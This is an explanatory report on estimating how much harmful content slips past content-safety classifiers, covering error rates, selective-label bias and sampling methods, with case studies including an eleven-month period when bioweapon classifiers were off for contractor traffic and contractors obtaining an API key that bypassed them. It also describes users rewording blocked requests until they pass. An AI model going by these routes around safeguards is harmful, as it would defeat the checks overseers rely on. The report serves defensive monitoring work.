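# Monitoring false negatives in content-safety classifiers

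## What does a content-safety gate do, and what counts as a miss?

A content-safety classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of content breaks a written policy, such as a ban on threats or sexual images. Social networks run these classifiers on posts, and AI companies run them on users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. A classifier is a gate if its verdict immediately determines whether an item goes through.

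A gate makes two kinds of error. It can block something the policy permits (a wrong block) or allow something the policy forbids (a miss). Misses are harder to count in live traffic, mainly because nobody has labelled the items the gate let through.

### Where gates sit

The social network Bluesky publishes a log of its moderation decisions, which gives outsiders an unusually clear view of how a gate works. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi et al., 2026) analysed 10.6 million labels that the company's default moderation service put on posts during 2025. Pornography labels arrived a median of 5.5 seconds after the post, and they hide it from anyone who has not changed the default settings. Labels for rudeness or threats took a median of more than a week because people apply them, mostly to posts that someone has reported, so only the fast, automatic part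 of the system counts as a gate in this report.

A chatbot's gate can check the model's input or its output. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers check everything the Claude Fable 5 model reads, including requests, files and search results. They can block a reply before it starts or partway through. By default, a less capable model then answers instead.

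Some gates judge the prompt and the reply together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced a classifier that checked only the prompt with one that checks the reply in context as the model writes it, because a reply can look harmless when read without the prompt. A gate may therefore judge a post, a prompt, a reply or a whole exchange, and a count of misses means little unless the report specifies which of these was counted.

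### From score to verdict

Most classifiers produce a score, usually between 0 and 1, and a separate rule compares it with a threshold. Google's *Safety and content filters*, the documentation for filters on its Gemini models, includes a sample reply that scored 0.95 for dangerous content and 0.11 for hate speech. The filter blocked it because of the first score. Another sample scored 0.72 for harassment, which Google rates as "medium", and the strictest setting blocked it. The same reply would have passed if the developer had picked the setting that blocks only "high" scores. According to Google's *Safety settings*, which covers the Gemini API, the adjustable filters are off by default. They also act on how likely the content is to be unsafe and ignore how severe the harm would be, so content with a small chance of causing grave harm can pass.

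Raising a threshold produces fewer wrong blocks and more misses; lowering it does the reverse. Operators tend to set the threshold high when the gate's action is drastic. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020), an account of how platforms enforce their rules, says that automatic deletion on a social network needs very high confidence from the classifier. By contrast, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that many were harmless, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests.

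A count of misses should treat the classifier and its rules as one gate, because the rules can let through unsafe posts that the classifier scored highly. On Bluesky, a commercial service scores each image on many visual concepts, and Bluesky's software turns some of those scores into labels. The self-harm label, for instance, needs a score of at least 0.96. Singh and colleagues searched for unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones and judged 36 of them unsafe. Of these, 22 had scored 0.55 or more on a concept that the rules check, but below the threshold for a label. The other 14 had high scores only on concepts that no rule checks, so changing the thresholds would not have stopped them. The researchers used rules that Bluesky published in 2024 and may have changed since, though those rules reproduced 93% of the live labels the researchers tested.

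One common way to choose a threshold doesn't take misses into account. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the gate would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. This sensibly limits the nuisance to users, but two classifiers can both flag 0.1% of ordinary chats while one catches nearly every violating exchange and the other hardly any. Cunningham and colleagues therefore had to test for misses separately, by paying people to attack the system.

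### The four outcomes

The terms come from statistics and are easy to reverse. "Positive" means violating, much as a positive medical test means the test found the disease. Blocking an item is a positive prediction and allowing it is a negative one, so a gate that allows too much has many false negatives. Anthropic's biology announcement likewise defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its scope, and a false negative as in-scope content that it fails to catch.

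Suppose that 1,000,000 items reach a gate and 1,000 of them violate policy. The gate blocks 1,500 items, of which 800 violate policy. These numbers are invented, and the other figures are calculated from them.

| | Gate blocks | Gate allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating items | 800 (true positives) | 200 (false negatives: misses) | 1,000 |
| Permitted items | 700 (false positives: wrong blocks) | 998,300 (true negatives) | 999,000 |
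| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Someone has to decide which items belong in the top row. This decision is the reference label, and it usually comes from trained people applying the written policy. They do not always agree. In the Bluesky study, two of the researchers labelled 2,000 posts as safe or unsafe and agreed on 91% of them; a third settled the rest. Because the policy is the standard, the gate has not missed anything if it passes a harmful post that the policy permits. The fault in that case lies with whoever wrote the policy.

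*Clio* (2024), Anthropic's account of a tool that groups conversations by topic, gives examples of misses at a chatbot. The company's classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, although its usage policy forbade such translations. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Some of the unflagged conversations may well have stayed within the policy, so these percentages can guide further review but do not measure recall.

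### The rates, and why accuracy is the wrong one

Each of the usual measures is one number from the table divided by another.

| Measure | Calculation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence among all items | violating items ÷ all items | 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1% |
| Precision | violating items blocked ÷ all items blocked | 800 ÷ 1,500 = 53.3% |
| Recall | violating items blocked ÷ all violating items | 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80% |
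| False negative rate | misses ÷ all violating items | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% |
| False omission rate | misses ÷ all items allowed | 200 ÷ 998,500 ≈ 0.02% |
| Accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all items | 999,100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 99.91% |

The gate's accuracy of 99.91% is barely higher than the 99.9% scored by a gate that allows everything, which would be wrong only about the 1,000 violating items. Accuracy can also rise while the gate gets weaker. A gate that blocked only 500 items, 400 of them violating, would make 600 misses and 100 wrong blocks. That is 700 errors against the original gate's 900, so its accuracy would rise to 99.93%, even though it would let through three times as many violating items.

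The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that regulators should interpret it as precision and recall. To illustrate, they built a crude filter that removes comments containing any keyword on a short list, and ran it on 1.7 million news-site comments, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but found only a third of the toxic ones.

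### Two rates that share a name

The false negative rate and the false omission rate have the same numerator, the misses. They differ in what they divide it by, and when violating items are rare the results are nowhere near each other: 20% and 0.02% in the example, a factor of about a thousand. On Bluesky, Singh and colleagues judged 27 of 1,000 random posts to be unsafe, of which the service had labelled 6. The false negative rate is 21 out of 27, or 78%. The false omission rate is 21 out of 994, or 2.1%. (For the kinds of harm that Bluesky labels automatically, it caught 6 of 10. These are small counts, and the rates are correspondingly rough.)

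Some papers, including one by Wei and colleagues, use "false negative rate" to mean the share of violating items among the content still visible. Wei and colleagues calculate recall correctly, so the label causes no error within their paper, but it will mislead readers who use the number elsewhere. For the keyword filter, that share is 4.1%. If this were a false negative rate in the standard sense, recall would be about 96%, but it is actually 33%.

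The same usage appears in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022), a study of Reddit in which people checked comments that a set of classifiers had flagged. The researchers also labelled 400 unflagged comments from 2020, found that 1.25% broke a norm, and described this as a low false negative rate. But the share of violations that the classifiers missed also depends on how many unflagged comments there were for each flagged one. About 20% of flagged comments were violations, so if unflagged comments outnumbered flagged ones by sixteen to one, both groups would contain about the same number of violations, and the classifiers would have found only half of the total.

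*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a third denominator, all items. It distinguishes the false negative rate from false-negative prevalence, which is the number of misses divided by the number of all items. False-negative prevalence equals the prevalence of violating items multiplied by the false negative rate, so on any fixed set of comments, the model with the higher recall must have the lower false-negative prevalence. The paper's results on one set are inconsistent with this. One way of updating the model gives 87.8% recall with 6.1% false-negative prevalence, and another gives 85.0% with 5.0%. Either one of those figures is wrong or the two models were not tested on the same comments.

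*Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* uses "prevalence" to mean only the violating content that enforcement missed, which in the example would be 0.02%, not 0.1%. The paper also recommends counting views rather than posts, because a miss is worse when more people see it.

The false omission rate is still useful because reviewers can estimate it directly by labeling a random sample of allowed items. Recall can then be calculated from it. The false omission rate times the number of allowed items gives the number of misses, here 200. Precision times the number of blocked items gives the number of violating items caught, here 800. Recall is therefore 800 ÷ (800 + 200), or 80%.

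### Why a test before launch does not give the live rate

Developers nearly always score a gate on a labelled test set before they switch it on. One reason the results may not hold for real traffic is that test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of violating items, since otherwise there would be almost nothing to test. If the example gate behaves exactly as before on 500 violating and 500 permitted items, its recall is still 80%. But 100 of the roughly 600 items it allows are now misses, so the false omission rate rises from 0.02% to about 17%, and precision rises from 53% to nearly 100%.

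A gate's recall can change when the mix of violations changes, even though it doesn't depend on the proportion of items that are violating. Suppose the gate catches 90% of blatant violations and 50% of veiled ones. On a test set where 95% of the violations are blatant, its recall is 88%. In live traffic where only 75% are blatant, its recall is 80%, so a team relying on the test would expect 120 misses per thousand violations when there are 200. OpenAI's paper *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) describes this sort of mismatch as a likely "large distribution shift" between public data and a company's own traffic.

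Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much a test can overstate the performance of classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Fomin trained the classifiers on a pool of 18 datasets and scored them by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC was 0.997 on unseen prompts from datasets in the training pool, but 0.912 when the whole dataset was held out of training. Accuracy on individual datasets dropped by 1 to 25 points. The scores fell partly because many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could do well on datasets it had trained on by recognising which one a prompt came from.

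Tests can also overstate misses. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports how safely its model responds to conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, and cautions that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Those tests cover the model's own replies, not a gate, but a gate's test set built from hard cases would overstate misses for the same reason.

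Users also change what they write, sometimes because a gate blocked them. Xin and colleagues mention coded language and shifting targets, and their experiments give some idea of the size of the effect. They tested two classifiers, each with a threshold meant to catch 85% of toxic comments in data like its training data. The first, trained on comments from a news-site platform, caught 84.5% of the toxic ones among later comments from the same platform. The second, trained on a different collection of toxic comments, caught 71% on DynaHate, a dataset of hate speech that people had written to defeat classifiers. Not all ordinary users are trying to defeat the gate, so 71% is probably too low an estimate for most live traffic, though perhaps not for traffic from people whose posts the gate has already blocked.

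## Why does a gate that allows too much raise no alert?

Once a gate is live, its operator learns about errors mainly from appeals, reviewers' labels and counts of blocked items, all of which begin with a block. When the gate allows an item it should have blocked, normally the only trace is a record that looks like those of correctly allowed items.

### How the feedback works

Suppose a gate wrongly blocks a nurse's question about overdoses. The nurse sees that the question didn't go through and can appeal. If the nurse does, a reviewer decides that the policy permits the question and records an error. The operator then has a labelled example of a wrong block, which it can count and use to retrain the classifier.

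When the gate allows a request that breaks the policy, the person who made it gets what they asked for and has no reason to tell anyone. In a private chat with an AI model, no other user sees the request. Reviewers won't see it either if their queue holds only blocked items and appeals.

Each appeal gives the team a specific reason to loosen the gate, but nobody has found the misses that would be reasons to tighten it. If the team raises the threshold, appeals fall and nobody sees the extra misses. If the team then retrains the classifier on its reviewers' labels, the new version learns about the kinds of item the old one blocked but very little about the kinds it let through.

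### The same records with ten times as many misses

The gate in the running example blocked 1,500 of 1,000,000 items, 800 of which were violating, and missed another 200 violating items. Suppose it had missed 2,000 instead but blocked the same items.

| | With 200 misses | With 2,000 misses | Known from blocked items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items blocked | 1,500 | 1,500 | Yes |
| Block rate | 0.15% | 0.15% | Yes |
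| Violating items blocked | 800 | 800 | Yes |
| Wrong blocks | 700 | 700 | Yes |
| Precision | 53.3% | 53.3% | Yes |
| All violating items | 1,000 | 2,800 | No |
| False omission rate | 0.02% | 0.2% | No |
| Recall | 80% | 29% | No |

Reviewers could label all 1,500 blocked items correctly and still not know the classifier's recall. Recall is 800 ÷ (800 + misses), and the blocked items supply only the 800, the number of harmful items correctly blocked. The number of misses could be anything from zero to 998,500, the number of items allowed, so recall could be anything from 100% down to 0.08%. Reviewing more blocked items gives a better estimate of precision but doesn't narrow that range.

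A team that calculates recall only from its labelled items will get 100% in both cases, because the only violating items with labels are the ones the gate blocked.

### Selective labels and verification bias

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. In one of their examples, a judge decides whether to release a defendant on bail before trial, and the court can observe whether defendants fail to appear only among those released. The judge's decisions therefore determine which outcomes are available for evaluating those decisions. Similarly, only the items a gate blocks get labels.

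For bail, extrapolating from labelled cases to similar unlabelled ones can fail to fill the gap, because the judge may have noticed something in court that isn't in the data. A jailed defendant may therefore differ from a released one who looks the same on paper. Lakkaraju and colleagues partly got around this by using differences in leniency between judges. Lenient judges release people whom stricter ones would jail, so their cases supply some of the missing outcomes.

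A gate with one fixed threshold offers no such variation. If the operator once used a stricter threshold, it may still have labels for items that scored between the old threshold and the new one. Those labels would help it estimate how many violating items score just below the current threshold, but not how many score near zero.

Medical researchers call the same problem verification bias. Doctors are more likely to order an invasive confirmatory procedure, such as a biopsy, for patients who tested positive. A study that counts only patients who had the procedure will usually exaggerate the test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall). In 1983 Begg and Greenes published a correction. It takes the share of verified patients who have the disease, separately for positive and negative test results, and applies each share to everyone who got that result.

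Here is how it would work for the gate. Suppose reviewers label all 1,500 blocked items and a random 1% of the allowed ones, and find two misses. Among the labelled items, the gate caught 800 violating items out of 802, or 99.8%. The correction scales the two misses up to 200, which brings recall down to 80%. (Two is far too small a count to rely on in practice.)

The correction assumes that, among allowed items, reviewers are no more likely to check a violating item than a non-violating one. A random sample meets this assumption, but user reports don't. If users report 100 allowed items and 20 turn out to be violating, applying that 20% to all allowed items gives an estimate of almost 200,000 misses when there are really 200.

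### What a falling block rate can mean

The block rate is easy to monitor because it needs no reviewers. It is tied to the other measures by an identity:

block rate = prevalence × recall ÷ precision

In the example, the block rate is 0.1% prevalence × 80% recall ÷ 53.3% precision = 0.15%. Suppose the block rate halves, so that the gate now blocks 750 items per million. Reviewers find that 400 of them are violating, so precision hasn't changed. The blocked items look the same whether prevalence has halved, in which case the gate missed 100 of 500 violating items, or recall has halved, in which case it missed 600 of 1,000.

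The second possibility doesn't require any change to the gate. Users who reword a blocked request until it passes can lower the block rate while adding to the misses. Misses can also rise while the block rate stays steady. If the number of violating items doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 and recall halves from 80% to 40%, the gate still catches 800, but misses rise from 200 to 1,200.

An operator that deliberately loosens a gate has to find out which of the blocks it removed were wrong and which were correct. A drop as large as the 85% fall in Fable 5's biology-related blocks could add very few misses or a great many, and only a separate count of misses can show which.

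### Classifiers with few false alarms can miss a lot

If few people complain about wrong blocks, the classifier may be accurate, or it may block very little. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found examples of both by testing general-purpose language models and purpose-built safety classifiers on the same items from seven public datasets. Each dataset supplied about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful.

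Two of the general-purpose models, OLMo-2-7B and gpt-5.4-mini, wrongly flagged almost the same share of harmless items (9.8% and 9.7%), but OLMo-2-7B missed 54.1% of the harmful items while gpt-5.4-mini missed 19.4%. If both had been gates on this mix of items, they would have drawn about the same number of justified appeals. Llama-3.1-8B missed only 8% of harmful items but flagged 85% of harmless ones, which any operator would notice at once.

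The OLMo-2-7B figure depends partly on how Hu posed the question. The models chose between two lettered answers. On some datasets, swapping the letters made OLMo-2-7B or Gemma-2-9B, another model in the test, switch from mostly one kind of error to mostly the other.

The purpose-built classifiers, often called guards, are closer to what companies use as gates. Hu tested four of them, leaving out one dataset about everyday morality. All four had fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, whose false-alarm rate averaged 32.9%. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

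ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm and the datasets cover many more, so it would probably do better if scored only on the harms it is meant to detect. But an operator with a broader policy that used ShieldGemma as its only gate would allow content with the other harms, and the users responsible would not appeal. These test-set results show that a classifier can have a low false alarm rate and still miss a lot of harmful content, but they don't show how many misses to expect in live traffic.

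Hu also combined the two errors into one cost:

cost = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the prevalence of harmful content and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. When at most 5% of content was harmful and the two errors counted equally, this formula ranked OLMo-2-7B best, even though it missed more than half of the harmful content. At the running example's prevalence of 0.1%, having no gate at all would do even better, and OLMo-2-7B would be worth using only if a miss were more than about 213 times as bad as a false alarm. That threshold would be much lower on ordinary traffic, since some of Hu's harmless items come from a dataset designed to provoke false alarms. Still, a team that counts both errors equally can choose a gate that blocks very little, even if it knows exactly what each gate misses.

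### The opposing view: misses are the errors people see

tianpan.co's *The Two-Sided Cost of AI Content Filters* argues that the asymmetry runs the other way. When harmful content gets through, someone posts a screenshot, users report it and the company investigates. When a filter wrongly blocks a doctor or a novelist, they often give up and go to another product, and the company sees only a lost customer some weeks later. On this view, teams hear too much about misses and therefore build filters that are too strict.

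The 700 wrong blocks in the example would probably produce far fewer than 700 appeals, because an appeal takes effort and a wrong block can be easy to ignore, as when a Claude Fable 5 user gets an answer from a less capable model instead. But an operator can measure wrong blocks without appeals, by reviewing a sample of the 1,500 items it blocked. To find the 200 misses, it has to search through 998,500 allowed items.

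User reports can reveal that a classifier misses harmful content, but on their own they don't show how many misses there are. A screenshot proves that there was at least one. Estimating the total from the number of reports requires knowing what share of misses users report. An operator would get 20 valid reports if users reported 10% of 200 misses or 1% of 2,000. To find out which share is correct, the operator has to count the misses some other way.

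On Pinterest, user reports appear to be a poor guide to how much violating content people see. The company uses random samples labeled by a language model to estimate each day what share of views went to content that broke each of several policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that these estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports across policies. They argue against relying on reports alone because people under-report many harms, some users don't report content they went looking for, and rare violations produce too few reports to reveal a trend.

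Noise in Pinterest's own estimates could partly explain the weak correlation, particularly for rare violations, where a few labelling mistakes matter a lot. Dobi and colleagues treat the samples as a supplement to reports. That seems right because, unlike a prevalence estimate, a report identifies a specific item that someone can remove.

The opposing view is strongest when a violating item reaches someone who didn't want it, can tell that something is wrong and can easily report it. Public harassment often meets all three conditions. On Bluesky, reports lead to most of the labels for rudeness and threats. The view is weaker for pornography or drug sales, where the audience may have come for the content, and for scams, which work only while the victim doesn't recognise them.

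User reports are the weakest check on chatbots, where usually the only person who sees a harmful reply is the one who asked for it. In June 2026, Anthropic began asking Claude to assess the safety of each conversation right after responding, including whether the user might be seeking something harmful. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that this revealed large-scale misuse "not identified by other methods". Those methods presumably included more than real-time gates, so this isn't a direct count of any gate's misses, but it shows that large-scale misuse of a chatbot can escape a company's existing checks.

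Both views can be true, even of the same company. A team may be too strict about the kind of content that last caused a scandal and too lax about kinds that nobody reports.

### Eleven months with no gate

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that one of its gates had not been running on part of its traffic. The details below come from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

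Anthropic uses classifiers to block exchanges that could help someone build a biological weapon. The first models with these safeguards came out in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers checked nothing on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

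Outside vendors vetted these people, and many of the vendors had weak screening. According to a footnote in the report, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of them. A job as a red-teamer, someone who tests a model by trying to make it misbehave, would have been enough.

The cause was a flag, meant only for Anthropic's internal use, that turned off both blocking and logging for the traffic. Because the traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", anyone looking for it afterwards would have had to search the raw transcripts.

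The classifiers never ran on these exchanges, which made this an extreme case of a gate that allows everything. If any exchanges violated policy, recall on them was zero. The failure went unnoticed for the reasons already given. The classifiers blocked no contractors, so there were no appeals, and reviewers received nothing to label. Even the block rate would have looked normal, because the classifiers had been off on these platforms from the start and the rate had never been higher.

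A gate that isn't running is easier to detect than one that misjudges, because the operator doesn't have to label any items. It can compare the number of exchanges from each source of traffic with the number of classifier verdicts. Here the comparison would have shown millions of exchanges and no verdicts. But the operator has to know to include the source. Anthropic's previous risk report came out in February 2026, while the gap was still open, and the company later said it hadn't considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk.

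After finding the gap, Anthropic used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message that people had sent during the affected period for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random.

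They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could be used for harmful as well as legitimate purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The sweep is good evidence against widespread, blatant misuse, but weaker evidence against misuse by one careful person. The staff chose what to read from transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so they would not have seen anything it missed. They also read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, even though red-teaming was the job singled out in the footnote. If 20 of the 378 had been genuine misuse, a random sample of 30 would have included none of them about 18% of the time. Red-teamers also ask for harmful things as part of their job, so real misuse might have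 been hard to recognise even for someone reading the transcript.

An outside tip revealed a second failure in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks by then.

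Anthropic wrote that discovering the contractor gap suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the document, calls this the right thing to worry about and notes how long such mistakes tend to last. It adds that if someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, there is a good chance they would have found a route the classifiers didn't cover rather than a jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat the safeguards).

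## How many allowed items must be reviewed to estimate the misses?

Reviewers can count misses that nobody reports by labelling a random sample of the items a gate allowed. The method needs no second model, but misses are usually so rare among allowed items that a precise estimate takes a huge number of labels. Operators can reduce that number by sampling more heavily among items with high classifier scores, but the reduction is limited because some misses have low scores.

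### A simple random sample

If reviewers label n randomly chosen allowed items and find k misses, the estimated false omission rate is k ÷ n, which converts to a number of misses and then to recall as before. In the running example, where the gate correctly blocked 800 violating items, finding two misses in a sample of 10,000 allowed items happens to give the correct answers of 200 misses and 80% recall. But about one in seven samples of that size would contain no misses, giving an estimated recall of 100%, and another one in seven would contain four or more, giving an estimate of 67% or less.

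The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the false omission rate. Here it is about 0.014 percentage points, or 141 misses. The textbook 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −77 to 477 misses. The formula gives an impossible negative number of misses because it assumes a symmetrical bell curve, which poorly describes a count as small as two.

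An exact binomial interval avoids the problem. For two misses in 10,000 items, its limits are 0.0024% and 0.072%. If the true miss rate were at the lower limit, a sample of that size would contain two or more misses only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper limit, the sample would contain two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. These limits correspond to 24 and 721 misses among all allowed items, so recall could be anywhere from 53% to 97%.

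The Bluesky figures from Singh and colleagues are similarly uncertain because the counts are small. The service had labelled 6 of the 27 unsafe posts, which puts recall between 11% and 41% using the Wilson interval, another formula suited to small counts. In the automatically labelled categories, it had labelled 6 of 10, which gives a range of 31% to 83%.

### How many labels a precise estimate takes

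When misses are rare, the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many of them reviewers find. If they find k misses, the margin of error is about 1.96 ÷ √k as a share of the estimate, so getting within 20% of the true number takes about 96 misses. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019), which describes how YouTube estimates the share of violating videos, gives the same rule of thumb of roughly 100 violating items for an error of 20%. For YouTube policies that were rarely violated, a uniform random sample usually contained no violating videos.

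The number of labels required is (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² × (1 − p) ÷ p. Wei and colleagues calculated the first three rows below, and the last row applies the same formula to the running example.

| False omission rate | Labels to get within 20% | Labels to get within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,458 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 |
| 0.02% | about 480,000 | about 1.9 million |

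An annotator working for Wei and colleagues labelled about 600 Reddit comments an hour. At that speed, 480,000 labels would take 800 hours, and long chatbot conversations would take far longer. (A sample this large is nearly half of the running example's traffic. If the operator cares only about those particular items and not about future traffic, a standard correction reduces the requirement to about 324,000.)

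Operators can often settle for less, because recall is less sensitive than the number of misses. An error in the number of misses changes recall by roughly

recall × (1 − recall) × relative error in misses

At 80% recall, a 20% error in the estimated number of misses changes the recall estimate by only about 3 percentage points. If the operator can accept a wider range, it could label 65,000 items, find about 13 misses, and put recall between 70% and 88%. This range assumes the operator knows the 800 exactly, and it has to be wider if the operator estimates the 800 from a sample of blocked items.

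The operator could instead sample all traffic, both blocked and allowed, and calculate recall, the share of violating items that the gate blocked. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) makes this calculation for software that scans AI agents' transcripts for problems. With 100 known violations, it can measure a recall of about 85% to within 8.5 percentage points. At the running example's prevalence of 0.1%, finding 100 violations would take about 100,000 labels. Sampling only the allowed items is slightly more efficient here, because the operator can find the 800 blocked violations by reviewing 1,500 blocked items.

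### When reviewers find no misses

Allowed items may include misses even if a sample of them contains none. The textbook confidence interval is unhelpful in this case because its width is zero. The rule of three is a better guide. If n sampled items contain no misses, the 95% upper limit on the share of allowed items that are misses is about 3 ÷ n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happened.

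The rule follows from the chance of finding no misses in a random sample of n allowed items. If p is the share of allowed items that are misses, this chance is (1 − p)ⁿ. It falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so a higher share would probably have produced at least one miss in the sample.

If reviewers find no misses in 3,000 allowed items, the false omission rate could still be 0.1%. In the running example, that would mean about 1,000 misses and a recall of about 44%. At the true rate of 0.02%, about 55% of samples of 3,000 would contain no misses, so an operator shouldn't be surprised or reassured by that result.

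A sample with no misses can still rule out very low recall. If the gate had missed 2,000 items, for a recall of 29%, a sample of 3,000 would contain no misses only about once in 400 draws. To show that recall is at least 80%, the operator would need a sample of about 15,000 with no misses, which would occur only 5% of the time if recall were exactly 80%.

User reports can supply a limit in the other direction. As *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out, each allowed item that a user reports and a reviewer confirms as violating is a known miss, so recall can be no higher than

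items correctly blocked ÷ (items correctly blocked + confirmed misses)

With 20 confirmed misses, recall in the running example is at most 800 ÷ 820, or 97.6%. Calculating this upper bound requires no extra reviews, but the operator needs to sample allowed items to estimate how far below 97.6% recall might be. An operator that wants an upper bound for its whole moderation system, not just the gate, also needs to count violating items that its other processes removed as caught, or the bound will be too low.

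### The elusion test

Lawyers use the same check on discarded documents. Each side in a lawsuit may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails for those relevant to the case, usually with keywords or a classifier. To test the search, lawyers review a random sample of the documents it did not select. They call the share that is relevant "elusion", which is another name for the false omission rate.

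Grossman and Cormack (2020) warn in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* that elusion by itself "conveys no useful information." If 1% of the documents are relevant, a search that finds none of them has an elusion rate of only 1%. Similarly, a gate that allowed everything in the running example would have a false omission rate of 0.1%. The rate becomes useful when the lawyers multiply it by the number of discarded documents and compare the result with the number of relevant documents they found.

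Grossman and Cormack also criticise the custom of reviewing about 2,400 documents because a statistical calculator gives that sample a "2% margin of error". The margin is 2% of the whole collection, not 2% of the relevant documents. For the gate in the running example, that margin would be a hundred times the rate the operator wanted to measure.

Grossman and Cormack suggest splitting the 2,400 labels, with 1,600 going to documents that the software excluded. If none of those 1,600 is relevant, elusion could still be as high as 0.23%. (The rule of three gives 0.19%. Their figure is higher because their two-sided interval leaves a 2.5% chance above the upper limit instead of 5%.) For the gate, a rate of 0.23% would mean about 2,300 misses and a recall of 26%.

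Grossman and Cormack recommend shuffling the sampled documents together so that reviewers can't tell which ones the search selected, because knowing this influences their judgements. The same advice applies to gates, since a reviewer who knows that the gate allowed an item may be inclined to agree with that decision. Reviewers also have to apply the same standard to blocked and allowed items. If lenient reviewers label the blocked items and strict ones label the allowed items, the recall calculation combines two different definitions of a violation.

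In a 2023 patent case, a search had a very low elusion rate but had probably missed most of the relevant documents. Deal Genius, one of the companies involved, had produced 54 documents after redoing some of its email searches. It then reviewed 2,397 of the 590,706 documents left over and found two more that were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Favro, in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, mentions 2% as an example of a rate that parties might agree to accept.

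Scaled up, however, two relevant documents in 2,397 means that about 490 were left behind, nine times as many as the company had just produced. The exact interval for that estimate is about 60 to 1,780. Even 60 would mean this round of searching had missed more than half of the relevant documents. One additional search term found 28 more documents, all relevant, and another matched 50. Favro, the special master whom the court had appointed to settle such disputes, ordered Deal Genius to review those 50 and concluded that further elusion testing was warranted.

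### Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

An allowed item that scored just below the gate's threshold is more likely to be a miss than one that scored near zero, but simple random sampling doesn't use the scores. In stratified sampling, the operator groups the allowed items by score and reviews a random sample from each group. The operator then scales up the number of misses found in each sample to the size of its group and adds the results to estimate the total.

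Suppose the 50,000 highest-scoring allowed items contain 150 of the 200 misses and the remaining 948,500 contain the other 50. Reviewers label 5,000 items from each group.

| | 50,000 highest-scoring items | Other 948,500 items |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 150 | 50 |
| Share that are misses | 0.3% | 0.005% |
| Items reviewed | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Items that each reviewed item represents | 10 | 190 |
| Average number of misses found | 15 | 0.26 |
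| Standard error of the estimate | 39 misses | 97 misses |

The two standard errors combine to √(39² + 97²), or about 105 misses, compared with 141 for 10,000 items drawn at random. A simple random sample would need about 18,000 labels to reach the same standard error. Reviewers would also find about 15 misses instead of two, which gives the operator more examples to learn from.

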